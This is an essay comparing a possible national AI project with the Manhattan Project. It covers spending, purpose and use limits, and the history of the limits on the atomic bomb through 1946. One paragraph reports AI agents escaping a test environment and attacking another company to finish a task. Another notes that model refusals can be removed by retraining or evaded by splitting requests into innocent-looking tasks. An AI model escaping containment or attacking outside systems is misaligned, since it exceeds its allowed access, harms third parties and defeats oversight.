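| Four companies' planned capital spending, 2026 | $725 billion | 2.4% | $725 billion |

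Relative to the economy, the four companies planned to spend about six times as much in one year as the bomb programme did in its peak year (725 ÷ 122 = 5.9). At that rate, they would match the programme's entire cost in about 115 days (229 ÷ 725 × 365). The comparison is rough, because some of the $725 billion pays for things other than AI or for sites abroad, and the GDP figure is from 2025. Even half of the $725 billion would be about three times the wartime peak.

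Berg and Ho's estimate of how large a national training run could be is now more than a year old, but the calculation is still instructive. They assumed spending at Apollo's share of GDP for three years, with a fifth of the money going on things other than hardware. A dollar then bought chips capable of about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second, and they expected that to improve by 30 per cent a year. They had the chips run for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40 per cent of capacity, and doubled the result because training can use a faster, less precise number format:

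0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × 244 × 10⁹ × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 × 10⁶ × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations

A second method, based on projected sales of Nvidia's chips, gave about 3 × 10²⁹, and their headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹ lies between the two. The first method would give about 0.6 × 10²⁹ if spending matched the bomb programme's share of GDP, which was half of Apollo's. That is still about 2,800 times the computing that went into GPT-4. They warned that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips, that such a large buyer might push up prices, and that developers need time for smaller trial runs before a very large run.

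In 2025 Berg and Ho expected American companies to spend roughly that $244 billion a year on AI hardware anyway. The four companies plan to spend three times as much in 2026, though that includes buildings and other equipment. A national project might therefore change how AI development is organised more than how much is spent on it. Berg and Ho estimated that pooling the companies' chips would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power and bring progress forward by about a year.

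This weakens one of the usual ways of setting limits. Congress can attach conditions to the money it grants, but a company that doesn't need the money can refuse both. Such a company can also afford to lose a government customer that rejects the company's terms. The government would have to rely more on legal powers such as the Defense Production Act, which lets it put its orders ahead of other customers'. Berg and Ho thought a national project could use the Act to get its power supply built faster.

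### One device or a general tool

The purpose of the wartime bomb was easy to state, though it proved hard to hold the government to it. AI has no comparably narrow purpose. Minval Politika's *Foreign Affairs*, a Russian-language summary of a September 2026 article on the nuclear analogy, contrasts the relatively few applications of nuclear technology with the spread of AI into almost every part of the economy and national security. This difference is one of degree, since physicists also saw reactors as a source of power. But a reactor and a bomb are separate machines, so a government can build one without the other, whereas the same ability often makes an AI model both useful and dangerous.

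Suppose a charter allowed an AI project to build models only for defence and scientific research. The project could still train a model to find weaknesses in software, which helps engineers repair their own systems and attackers break into other people's. A model trained in chemistry for making medicines could also provide a good deal of information about poisons. A purpose clause broad enough to allow the useful work would exclude very little, and narrowing it to exclude the dangerous abilities might rule out the general intelligence that the sponsor was paying for.

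A programme can avoid part of this problem by building specialised models, as the Genesis Mission is doing for particular sciences. If the goal is AGI, drafters have to rely mostly on use limits. A ban on choosing human targets without human approval is much easier to write than a definition of legitimate defence research. But bans cover only the uses that drafters foresee, and a general-purpose model will have many unforeseen uses.

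### When is AGI one large project away?

The bomb's builders knew they had succeeded when the plutonium device exploded in July 1945. AI companies release one improved model after another, and people disagree about whether any of them counts as AGI. Limits that depend on completion are therefore hard to apply to an AI programme. For example, if a charter handed control to a civilian board once the system worked, officials could delay the transfer for years by saying that the system didn't work yet.

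A large project also needs a problem that money can solve. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) proposed a test for when AGI has become one, a stage they called the "runway". By then, researchers have made the main theoretical breakthroughs and can divide the remaining work into well-defined tasks for many teams to work on at once. Levin and Maas pointed out that even if the United States had spent 40 per cent of its GDP on military nuclear physics in 1932, it would probably not have had a bomb by 1935. Scientists did not yet know which problems to spend the money on, as they did by 1942.

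Levin and Maas use "runway" for the stage at which the route to AGI is clear enough that a large project could greatly speed up the work. They considered three possibilities: researchers had not yet reached the runway, they were already on it without knowing, or there was no runway because a single cheap discovery would complete the work. In 2020 they thought the first most likely, because almost none of the leading laboratories claimed to have a full plan for building AGI and none had secured even a few billion dollars a year, although several technology companies could have afforded that much.

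The second reason no longer applies. Levin and Maas defined a Manhattan-scale effort as one with ten to a hundred times the resources of existing projects, which would cost about $80 billion a year, more than private funders could afford. The four companies plan to spend an average of $181 billion each in 2026. By Levin and Maas's reasoning, such spending suggests that investors think AGI is within reach. But both investors and governments can be wrong. The Pentagon's research agency spent about $100 million a year on its Strategic Computing Initiative between 1983 and 1993, long before anyone knew how to build what it wanted.

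If there is a path to advanced AI, companies may already be on it, and a state that joined them now could not easily outspend them by the bomb programme's margin. Ten times one company's average budget would be about $1.8 trillion a year, or 6 per cent of GDP, which is fifteen times the bomb programme's share at its peak. A project that only pooled the companies' resources would be more realistic, but it would have to take control of work the companies already own.

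Levin and Maas worried about what governments would do once they recognised that AGI was within reach. A government gives up little by promising restraint while AGI seems remote, but breaking that promise could bring a decisive advantage once a large enough project looks likely to produce it.

### Copies and scarce materials

A thief who copies an AI model's weights has the finished product and needs only computers to run it, whereas a spy who stole the design of an atomic bomb still needed an industry to build it. Soviet scientists learned from espionage in 1943 that a reactor could run on natural uranium, but they had only a couple of tonnes of the metal. According to the head of their programme, the uranium they later took from Germany brought their first plutonium reactor forward by about a year.

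Uranium gave the wartime Allies a temporary point of control. Ord reports that the United States and Britain controlled about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade ore by the end of the war. Low-grade ore was too common for them to keep other countries from uranium for ever. Advanced chips are a similar point of control for training the largest models. Berg and Ho's project would need the equivalent of 27 million Nvidia H100s, chips common in AI data centres, and nobody could assemble that many without suppliers and electricity companies noticing.

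Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training one. The Hindustan Times columnist expects that people will soon need less than $300,000 of hardware to download, run and alter an advanced Chinese model. Inspectors can also track nuclear material much more easily than the components of AI, a difference that Minval Politika's summary lists among the main weaknesses of the analogy. Controlling chips can therefore limit who trains a frontier model, but it does little to restrict the use of copies already in circulation.

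Scarcity does little to restrain the government sponsoring a project. The American government bought up uranium to keep it from others and had plenty for its own bombs. A national AI project would get chips before its competitors, so a shortage would hold them back without limiting the project's own use of its model. To limit that use, someone outside the project would need some control over its chip supply.

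### Selling the product to the public

Gibbons finds that nuclear weapons and AI differ most in "surety", the Pentagon's term for keeping weapons safe, secure and under positive control. Nuclear-armed states guard their weapons with soldiers and design them to prevent unauthorised use. AI companies make money by getting their models to as many people as possible. She acknowledges some caution, such as Anthropic's decision to share Claude Mythos 5 with a limited group first so they could fix security weaknesses, but considers such steps modest.

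Gibbons also points to the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a closed test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face to get information that would help them finish their task. She concludes that surety will be much harder to achieve for AI than for nuclear weapons, which do not try to escape from storage. She wants stricter test environments and, where necessary, delayed releases.

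Surety guards against theft, accidents and unauthorised use. A president's order to launch is authorised use, so even perfect surety would not restrain it. Gibbons objects that the Manhattan Project framing works against caution. She recalls that signing the 1939 letter to Roosevelt became Albert Einstein's biggest regret, and she wants to give the government "space and time" to deal with the dangers of AI.

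Selling AI models to the public helps to limit how they are used. A company with millions of customers has to restrict some of them, so it already has rules on use and ways of enforcing them before any government asks for the product. Los Alamos had one customer and no reason to develop such rules. Public sale also lets outsiders try a model and report what it will and won't do. A secret project would lose this scrutiny, though it would also keep its models away from criminals.

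### A product that can refuse

A bomb works the same way whatever the reason for dropping it. A lock on a bomb can check whether someone has the right code, but it cannot tell a lawful target from an unlawful one. Developers can, however, train an AI model to accept or refuse requests based on their content, so that it helps translate a foreign military broadcast but refuses to compile files on domestic protesters. This kind of limit can take effect during an operation, even when no official or supplier is present to object.

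Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026) argues from a libertarian standpoint that developers should train models to restrain the state as well as criminals. It places the idea in the tradition of the "cypherpunks", activists who built encryption tools because they did not trust governments to obey their own privacy rules. Encryption stops an official from reading a message whatever the law allows. Ideally, a model trained to refuse a request would likewise refuse it regardless of the rank of the person asking.

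The comparison with encryption overstates how secure a model's refusals are. Encryption rests on mathematical problems that no known method can solve in practice, and its users hold their own keys. Refusals are learned tendencies that further training can weaken or remove, and they depend on what the user chooses to reveal about a request. An agency could describe surveillance as research or divide it into tasks that look innocent.

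Governments also have a reasonable objection, which Emil Michael of the Pentagon raised in March 2026 when he complained about depending on a provider that wanted "to insert their policy preferences in the middle of an operation". Commanders need to know beforehand what their equipment will do, and voters did not choose the company that trained the model. The supplier could meet much of that objection by publishing in advance the terms on which its model would refuse, but only if the government accepted them.

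Whoever trains the model decides which requests it refuses. In a fully centralised project, the state would train it, so officials could order a version without those refusals.

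## What limits did the bomb programme have during the war?

Three limits on the use of the bomb held during the war. The United States had to obtain British consent, the Secretary of War kept Kyoto off the target list, and after Nagasaki the president required his own approval for the release of any further bomb. Scientists asked for tighter limits in 1945 but got none. Nobody in authority made it a rule that the bomb was only for deterring Germany, though some scientists had believed that was its only purpose.

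| Date | Proposed limit | Who proposed it | Who could decide | Whom it bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 1939 | Build a bomb only to deter a German one | Individual scientists | Roosevelt, later Truman | Nobody |
| 19 August 1943 | No use against others unless Britain and the United States both consent | The two governments | Roosevelt and Churchill | Both governments |
| 11 June 1945 | Demonstrate the bomb before any attack on Japan | James Franck's committee in Chicago | Truman, on Stimson's advice | Nobody |
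| 16 June 1945 | Tell the Soviet Union, France and China before using it | The Scientific Panel | Truman, with British consent | Nobody |
| 17 July 1945 | Give Japan detailed terms and a chance to surrender | Leo Szilard and 69 others | Truman | Nobody |
| By 24 July 1945 | Spare Kyoto | Henry Stimson, Secretary of War | Stimson, with Truman's backing | Groves and the air force |
| 10 August 1945 | No further bomb without the president's authority | Truman | Truman | The armed forces |

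### From Germany to Japan

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, wanted the bomb's purpose strictly limited to deterrence. He reasoned that only the threat of retaliation could stop Germany from using a bomb. *leaving manhatten project* (Miller, 2005) quotes his later explanation: "My scenario never envisaged that we should use it, not even against the Germans."

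This was a private understanding. The preamble to the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), which set the terms of British and American collaboration, called the project vital to "our common safety in the present War" and named no enemy. By the spring of 1945 the official purpose was plainly wider than deterrence. In *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, Groves (1945) described the purpose as winning the war sooner and saving American lives, and added that a continued lead in atomic weapons would make the country's future much safer. He wrote this on 23 April, two weeks before Germany surrendered, and the purpose he described did not depend on a German bomb.

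According to Rotblat, in *Rotblat Account*, Groves remarked at a dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was recalling this forty years later and did not claim to have the exact words. But he remembered being shocked, because thousands of Soviet soldiers were then dying every day fighting Germany.

In November 1944 an American intelligence mission in Strasbourg found papers showing that Germany was not close to building a bomb. Once Rotblat learned that the Germans had given up, he asked to leave the project, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. In *Retrospective*, Holdren describes him as the only scientist to quit on moral grounds after it became clear that Germany would fail.

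Rotblat's departure was unlikely to encourage others to leave, because security officers kept his reason secret. They had compiled a dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat easily disproved it, and the intelligence chief conceded that it was worthless but still insisted that Rotblat tell no one why he was leaving. The official story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

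Rotblat talked to colleagues, both earlier and long afterwards, about why they stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether their calculations were right, and these scientists thought the debate about use should wait until after the test. Others put the debate off until the end of the war with Japan, because they believed a quick victory would save many American lives. A few agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought these groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide what to do with their work.

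That is one man's impression, and he had reason to see his own choice as exceptional. A simpler cause was that some people had not heard the news about Germany, or were not convinced by it. In *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory wrote in June 1945 that they had lived "in constant apprehension" of German progress until the last day of the European war, though they had every reason to follow the subject closely. A purpose limit that depends on a threat is of little use to people who cannot find out whether the threat still exists.

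### The British veto

The Quebec Agreement contained the only formal limit on use made before the bomb existed. Roosevelt and Churchill promised never to use the weapon against each other, never to use it against third parties without each other's consent, and not to give third parties information about it except by mutual consent. A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would oversee the work and settle disputes over what the agreement meant, though Canada had no veto.

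Britain consented to the use of the bomb against Japan on 4 July 1945, twelve days before the first test, at a Pentagon meeting chaired by Stimson. The Combined Policy Committee (1945) recorded Field Marshal Sir Henry Maitland Wilson's statement that his government agreed to the weapon's use. He added that Churchill might want to discuss the matter with Truman at their coming conference near Berlin. The recorded consent set no conditions on targets, warnings or the number of bombs.

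The Americans therefore did observe the rule, but this doesn't show how much it could have restrained them, because Britain wanted the same thing and never tried to refuse. The agreement set no penalty for a breach, and the Americans held the bombs. Churchill could have protested, withdrawn his scientists and perhaps damaged the alliance, but he could not have physically stopped an attack.

The agreement's rule on sharing information had more effect, and it favoured secrecy. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr argued that, to avoid an arms race, the Allies should tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it. As Ord tells it, Bohr persuaded Roosevelt, but Churchill rejected the idea out of hand. Roosevelt had promised in the agreement to share nothing without Churchill's consent, so Churchill's refusal had formal weight.

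### The Interim Committee

In May 1945 Stimson, with Truman's approval, set up an Interim Committee to advise on atomic policy. Its official task, as the Nuclear Museum quotes it, covered temporary wartime controls, publicity, and postwar research and legislation. It did not cover whether to use the bomb. Groves had already created a separate Target Committee to advise on how to use it.

The Interim Committee discussed using the bomb anyway when it met on 31 May with its Scientific Panel of four physicists: Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, who headed the Chicago laboratory. Over lunch they considered whether a harmless demonstration might persuade Japan to surrender. Gosling credits Lawrence with the suggestion, while *James Franck*, by Franck's grandson von Hippel (2010), credits Compton. The group objected that the bomb might fail, that the Japanese might shoot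 down the aircraft or move American prisoners into the area, and that an attack after a demonstration would lose the shock of surprise.

The Interim Committee recommended an attack without warning on a "dual target", meaning a war plant surrounded by workers' homes. Stimson reported its recommendations to Truman on 6 June 1945. The committee could only advise, but nobody above it asked for a different plan.

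### The Franck Report

James Franck was a German-born Nobel laureate who had worked on poison gas for Germany in the First World War. When Compton invited him to run chemistry at Chicago, Franck agreed on the condition that, if the bomb was ready before any other country had one, he could present his views on its use to someone at the highest level of policymaking. Scientists rarely have more leverage than when they are joining a project, and Franck used his to obtain a hearing but did not ask for a vote on the bomb's use.

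Franck invoked the promise in June 1945. Compton had briefed the Chicago staff on the Interim Committee's work and appointed six panels to study the consequences of nuclear energy. Franck chaired the panel on social and political questions, whose members included Szilard and the chemist Glenn Seaborg. The panel finished its report in five days.

The Franck Report makes one argument for the case where governments could agree to control atomic weapons, and another for the case where they could not. In the first case, a country that had built such a weapon in secret and dropped it without warning would find it very hard to persuade others to trust its promises. The committee therefore proposed to show the bomb first to representatives of the United Nations, "on the desert or a barren island". The United States might still use it on Japan afterwards if the United Nations and American public opinion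 approved, perhaps after an ultimatum to surrender or evacuate an area. The proposal would have extended the Quebec Agreement's principle of outside consent from one close ally to most of the world.

The Franck Report argued that if international agreement was impossible, even a demonstration might be a mistake. It would start the arms race at once, while the United States needed another five or six years to build a substantial stock of bombs. The report made an exception in case the public refused to pay for further work without seeing a result. It wanted the country's political leaders to treat the first use of the bomb as a question of long-term policy and not leave it to "military tacticians alone", but it never asked for a permanent ban on use.

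The Franck Report also answered the objection that Congress would expect something for its money. It said that the United States had large stocks of poison gas it had not used, and that polls suggested the public would disapprove of using it even to shorten the war. The report predicted that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American lead. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the report.

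The report was weaker on Japan. It expressed doubt that the first bombs would break Japanese resistance, but said little about how many people would die if the war went on, and offered no advice on what to do if a demonstration failed to impress anyone. Compton raised the point about deaths in a covering note when he, Franck and a colleague took the report to Washington. They did not see Stimson. Von Hippel writes that he was out of town, whereas the Nuclear Museum says an aide falsely told them he was. They left the report with his office, so Franck's condition was met only to the extent that the report was delivered. It is uncertain whether Stimson ever read it.

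Historians also doubt that a demonstration would have prevented the arms race. Von Hippel reports that Stalin gave his bomb programme top priority only after Hiroshima, which supports Franck's fears. But von Hippel also cites David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet programme, who argues that Stalin would have wanted a bomb whatever the Americans did. An explosion on a desert island would have shown Stalin much the same thing as Hiroshima did.

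### The Scientific Panel's reply

The Interim Committee had meanwhile asked the Scientific Panel to reconsider a demonstration. The Panel replied on 16 June with *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), a two-page document that Oppenheimer signed for all four members. The Panel acknowledged that their fellow scientists were divided. Some wanted a purely technical demonstration, while others thought that military use would save American lives and might even improve the prospects for peace. The Panel leaned towards the second group and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

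The Panel answered a narrower question than the one Franck had raised. Its assignment, which von Hippel quotes, was to say whether any demonstration seemed likely to end the war without an attack on a live target. Franck thought the war was almost won anyway, and wanted a demonstration mainly to make later international control possible. A demonstration could be worthwhile for that purpose even if it was unlikely to end the war. The Panel mentioned this diplomatic case in a sentence but did not examine it.

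The Scientific Panel did propose one limit, which was that before using the bomb, the United States should tell the Soviet Union, France and China, as well as Britain, that the weapon might soon be ready, and invite suggestions for cooperation. Officials adopted little of this. At the 4 July meeting, Stimson said he had advised Truman to tell Stalin about the work only if the talks at the coming conference were frank on other matters. Truman eventually told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force.

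The Panel ended its paper by disclaiming any special competence in political or military problems and any "proprietary rights" over atomic energy. The disclaimer is hard to fault as a statement of who should govern in a democracy, but it was an odd addition to a paper that had just endorsed military use of the bomb.

### Szilard's petition

Szilard had tried other routes before he turned to a petition. He had visited James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, who told him that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars. By July Szilard no longer expected to stop the bombing, but he wanted scientists to put their objections on record.

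Szilard sent an early version of his petition to colleagues at other sites on 4 July. In the covering letter, *Petition Request from Szilard to Edward Teller* (Szilard, 1945), he said the petition rested on "purely moral considerations". He reminded them that people were blaming ordinary Germans for failing to protest against Nazi crimes, and that the scientists would have less excuse for silence. Teller, a physicist at Los Alamos, disagreed. He thought that using the bomb in combat might show people how terrible it was and so help to prevent another war.

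The final version of *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) is dated 17 July, the day after the first test, and has 69 co-signers from the Chicago laboratory. It asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had been given detailed surrender terms and had refused them. Even then, it asked him to consider the effect on a future arms race. The signatories accepted that the decision was his.

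Truman never saw Szilard's petition. According to the Nuclear Museum, Szilard gave it to Compton, who passed it to Groves's deputy Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to Groves. Groves held it until August, then sent it to Stimson's office, where an assistant filed it as secret. Ord writes that the petition went through Byrnes, but he may be confusing it with Szilard's earlier visit to Byrnes. Groves later took action against Szilard and, according to Ord, fired many of the signatories.

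### Kyoto

Groves wanted to bomb Kyoto, the old imperial capital, first. Stimson struck it from the target list, and because military officers kept trying to put it back, he took the matter to Truman. Stimson's diary for 24 July, reproduced by Wellerstein in the documents for *The Most Awful Responsibility*, records that Truman agreed emphatically. Stimson's stated reason was that destroying Kyoto might embitter the Japanese so deeply that they would side with the Soviet Union after the war.

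The limit on bombing Kyoto held because Stimson had authority over the people who disagreed with him. Groves still called Stimson's action "interference" in the early 1960s, although he also claimed to have approved of it. But sparing Kyoto only changed which cities the Americans attacked. Hiroshima stayed on the target list, and about 70,000 people died there immediately.

Truman seems to have thought he had agreed to a stricter limit on the bomb's use than the air force was given. He wrote in his journal on 25 July that he had told Stimson to aim the bomb at military objectives and servicemen, "not women and children" (Truman, 1945). The order to the air force, completed the same day, contained no such restriction.

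Wellerstein takes the journal literally and argues that Truman mistook the choice between Kyoto and Hiroshima for a choice between a city and a military base. He also argues, according to Next Big Idea Club's *What You May Not Know About Truman*, that Truman learned the truth about Hiroshima only on 8 August and had no warning that a second bomb would follow within days. A telegram that Stimson showed Truman at Potsdam may have added to the confusion. It gave dates of about 6 and 24 August for bombs of the "tested type", but did not mention that an untested uranium bomb would be ready at nearly the same time as the first.

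Wellerstein acknowledges that most scholars read the journal differently. Truman may have been reassuring himself or writing for posterity. In the older account, he weighed the bomb against an invasion and chose the bomb to save lives. A defence in American Heritage (1995) stresses that he had a duty to his troops that his later critics did not have. Truman gave the older account himself, saying in December 1945 that he had made the most terrible decision a man ever had to make. Not Even Past, however, finds very little evidence that he ever made an affirmative decision. It concludes with certainty only that he did not stop a process already under way when he took office.

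The records best support that minimal account. Wellerstein's claim about what Truman believed is plausible, but it depends on reading a few private lines as sincere. If Wellerstein is right, Truman set a limit on the bomb's use and wrongly thought it was in force. Nobody had the job of comparing what Truman thought he had ordered with what the aircrews were about to do.

### The order of 10 August

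The strike order of 25 July let commanders drop further bombs as soon as the project could supply them. On 10 August, the day after Nagasaki, Groves wrote in a memo to General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, that the next plutonium core was ahead of schedule and that the Army could use it within about a week. Marshall wrote at the bottom: "It is not to be released over Japan without express authority from the President."

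That afternoon, Truman told his cabinet that he had ordered the atomic bombing to stop, according to the diary of the commerce secretary, Henry Wallace. Truman said that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible, and that he did not like killing "all those kids". Groves later tried to take credit for the halt, but Wellerstein finds that Groves was doing all he could at the time to have the next bomb ready, and that several generals wanted to use it.

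So this limit did restrain people who wanted to cross it, though only for a few days, because Japan surrendered on 14 August. It did not restrict the sponsor, since Truman was limiting his own officers and could still have authorised the next bomb himself. Coded locks later enforced the same principle mechanically.

### Were the scientists silenced or overruled?

One well-supported explanation for the scientists' failure is that secrecy shut them out. In 1941 Roosevelt confined nuclear policy to a small political group, and Vannevar Bush, who ran wartime research, told the atomic scientists not to consider, discuss or suggest policy. Ord, who thinks this was a serious mistake, cites Bush's diaries as evidence that one aim was to silence Lawrence and Compton. Groves's handling of the petition also fits this explanation.

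After the war, in 1946, one of the Franck Report's authors asked to publish it, and the project's censors demanded eight changes. Some concerned technical matters such as thorium, but others cut purely political passages. In *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, Wellerstein (2012) deciphered a sentence that someone had blacked out completely. In it, the authors apparently warned that other countries might come to see the United States as "a nascent Germany" if it used the bomb early and without notice.

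But silence cannot be the whole explanation. The Interim Committee had discussed a demonstration before Franck's panel existed, and it then asked four eminent physicists, two of whom Bush had wanted to keep quiet, to consider the idea again. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Prominent nuclear scientists did not recommend the atomic bombings of Japan* (2020) says officials ignored the Franck committee's advice. Arms Control Wonk (2011) says Stimson and his advisers, including Oppenheimer, found it unpersuasive, which seems closer to the truth about the demonstration. Being an insider did not help much either. Ralph Bard, who represented the Navy on the Interim Committee and had full access, had second thoughts and proposed in late June that Japan receive a few days' warning, but the plan did not change.

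Secrecy mainly limited who else could take part in the debate over using the bomb. The scientists could not appeal to Congress, the press or voters, and Groves controlled their access to the president. Their arguments therefore reached only a small group whose immediate concern was to end the war, and nobody seems to have offered Truman the option of a demonstration. A more open debate might still have led to the bombing of Hiroshima, given how the American public felt about Japan in 1945, but it would have forced someone with power to answer Franck's diplomatic argument.

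After August 1945 the Chicago scientists could speak openly, and they achieved much more. In The Atlantic's *The Scientists Who Understood Their Obligation to Humanity*, John Mark Hansen presents them as a model for AI developers. His best evidence comes from the months after the war, when they lectured, wrote articles and founded a journal. They also worked with colleagues from the other sites to build support in Congress for the Atomic Energy Act, which took the bomb programme away from the Army.

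## Could Oppenheimer separate building the bomb from governing it?

Oppenheimer separated building the bomb from governing it only during the war. At Los Alamos he built the bomb and left decisions about its use to officials. After the war he helped write a plan for putting atomic energy under international control, and he advised against building the hydrogen bomb. The government changed the plan, rejected the advice and revoked his security clearance in 1954.

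### Building first and arguing afterwards

Oppenheimer gave his fullest defence of the separation between building the bomb and governing it in April 1954, at a hearing before a security board of the Atomic Energy Commission. Polenberg (2002) abridged the transcript in *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*. Roger Robb, the board's lawyer, asked Oppenheimer whether he had supported dropping the bomb on Japan. Oppenheimer said he had done the job he was supposed to do: "I was not in a policymaking position at Los Alamos." He added that he would have done anything he was asked to do, including making the bombs in a different shape, if he thought it technically feasible.

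Robb asked Oppenheimer whether he would also have made a hydrogen bomb in those years. Oppenheimer said he would have, then added that "to run a laboratory is one thing. To advise the Government is another." On this view, a laboratory director carries out a task, while an adviser should tell the government whether he thinks the task is worth doing.

There are good reasons for this division of labour, partly because nobody had elected the physicists. John Lansdale, a wartime security officer who testified in Oppenheimer's favour, complained that brilliant scientists had an "almost maddening" habit of assuming they were competent in fields they knew nothing about. The Scientific Panel had disclaimed political competence in June 1945 for much the same reason.

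The line between building the bomb and governing it is harder to find in what Oppenheimer did. He told the board that he had helped to choose the target. When Secretary of War Stimson asked what scientists thought about using the bomb, Oppenheimer set out the arguments on both sides and did not endorse the arguments against using it. He was influencing policy when he decided how strongly to present those objections, even though his job was to build the bomb.

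His other argument was that people debate what to do with a technology only after it works. "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it," he said, adding that this was how it had gone with the atomic bomb. He was describing how he thought scientists behave, while explaining why his view of the hydrogen bomb had changed, though people often quote the line as a recommendation. He also said he did not think anybody had opposed making the atomic bomb, which overlooks Rotblat.

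Gordon Gray, the board's chairman, asked Oppenheimer whether he made a sharp distinction between developing a weapon and committing oneself to use it. Oppenheimer thought there was "a sharp distinction but in fact we have not made it". He said his strong objections to the hydrogen bomb began when he realised that the United States would tend to use any weapon it had. If he was right about that tendency, people who build a weapon make its use more likely, even if they leave the decision to others.

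Some of this testimony was self-protective. Robb wanted to suggest that a man who had helped to bomb Hiroshima could hardly have opposed a bigger bomb on moral grounds, and must have had some other motive. So Oppenheimer had good reason to play down his wartime role. His record after the war, which begins within months of Hiroshima, is better evidence of what he believed.

### A plan to own the dangerous work

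In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada publicly committed to seeking international control of atomic energy. Two months later the secretary of state, James Byrnes, asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out the safeguards. Its members included Groves and Vannevar Bush, who had done much to keep scientists out of policy during the war. The committee gave the work to five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority. Three were company executives, and the fifth was Oppenheimer, the only nuclear physicist in the group.

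The consultants spent seven weeks on almost nothing else. In March 1946, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed something much more ambitious than a treaty with inspectors. Historians usually call the document the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

The consultants proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would take over the dangerous activities, from raw materials through industrial production to research on explosives, and leave the rest to national governments and private firms. They didn't think it would be enough for countries to promise not to make bombs and for inspectors to check, because a plant built to make fuel for power stations could also make material for bombs. Inspectors would have to judge what the plant's owners intended, and each country would worry about what its neighbours might do with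 their plants. The consultants hoped that denaturing, a treatment meant to make nuclear material hard to use in a bomb, would make more activities safe enough to leave outside the Authority.

Under this arrangement, a country running its own enrichment plant would be breaking the rules whatever it said the plant was for, so nobody would need to prove bad intentions. Acheson's committee was impressed that the agency would have work of its own to do, and saw little hope in an agency with "merely police-like powers" facing national programmes.

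The plan would have taken effect in stages, with the Americans giving up their advantages gradually. Acheson's committee estimated that the information needed to start discussions might save a well-equipped country up to a year in a five-year bomb programme. The United States would share the details of bomb construction last. It would also have to stop making bombs at some point, but the committee left the timing to the government.

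This was the only limit Americans had seriously proposed by then that would eventually have taken the product out of their own government's control. It would have restricted the product's purpose by changing who had custody of it. Oppenheimer had helped draft the plan for this new world institution nine months after disclaiming competence in political matters.

### How Baruch changed the plan

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an elderly financier, to present the American proposal to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch kept the Authority but added that countries that broke the rules would face punishment, and that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape punishment. Andrei Gromyko replied for the Soviet Union on 19 June by proposing a ban on atomic weapons, according to the library of the International Panel on Fissile Materials.

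| | Consultants, March 1946 | Baruch, June 1946 | Soviet Union, June 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the dangerous plants? | An international authority | An international authority | National governments |
| What happens to American bombs? | Production ends at a stage still to be fixed | Production ends once controls and punishments are working | All countries destroy their stocks within three months of ratification |
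| What happens to violators? | Left for negotiation | Punishment that no country can veto | The Security Council deals with them and the veto remains |

Both governments wanted the other to give up its advantage first. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and factories while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could be confident about what was happening inside the Soviet Union.

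The UN's atomic commission adopted Baruch's plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, reported Gromyko's objection that abolishing the veto violated the UN Charter. The plan still had to pass the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could use the veto that Baruch wanted to remove. The plan had failed by early 1947, according to the Department of Energy's *International Control*, and the United States and the Soviet Union continued their weapons programmes.

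Baruch made agreement harder. During the negotiations, Time's *Atomic Age the Inflexibles* criticized him for treating the slightest change as an outrage and giving Gromyko three days to agree. It also objected to his main addition, punishment without a veto, because a country immoral enough to commit a major violation would probably refuse its punishment too. Punishing a great power meant war whether or not it had a veto.

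Whether the consultants' version would have succeeded is much less clear. It still required foreign officials to run mines and factories on Soviet soil, and Stalin already had a crash programme to build a bomb. Nobody formally offered him the plan without Baruch's additions, so we can only guess how he would have answered.

### Civilian control at home

Congress had meanwhile been deciding who would run the American programme. The War Department's bill of 1945 would have allowed serving officers to hold the top posts. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence supported it. By campaigning against it, many scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge did more for civilian control than Oppenheimer did. They preferred a bill from Senator Brien McMahon, and a version of that became the Atomic Energy Act in August 1946.

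Under the Act, the president appointed the Atomic Energy Commission's five members, with Senate confirmation. The Commission owned the fissile material and the plants that made it. The armed forces could comment through a liaison committee, and a joint committee of Congress oversaw the Commission. A General Advisory Committee of nine scientists and engineers gave technical advice, and Oppenheimer became its first chairman.

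All this changed who ran the programme but did not restrict its purpose. The Act made "the common defense and security" the paramount objective, and civilian control meant that the president decided how many bombs to make and when to hand them to the armed forces.

The Act also required the Commission to consider the character, associations and loyalty of anyone who wanted access to its secrets. Congress was thinking of spies, but the provision also gave the Commission a way to get rid of an adviser, because no scientist could give useful advice on weapons without a clearance.

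### The advice of October 1949

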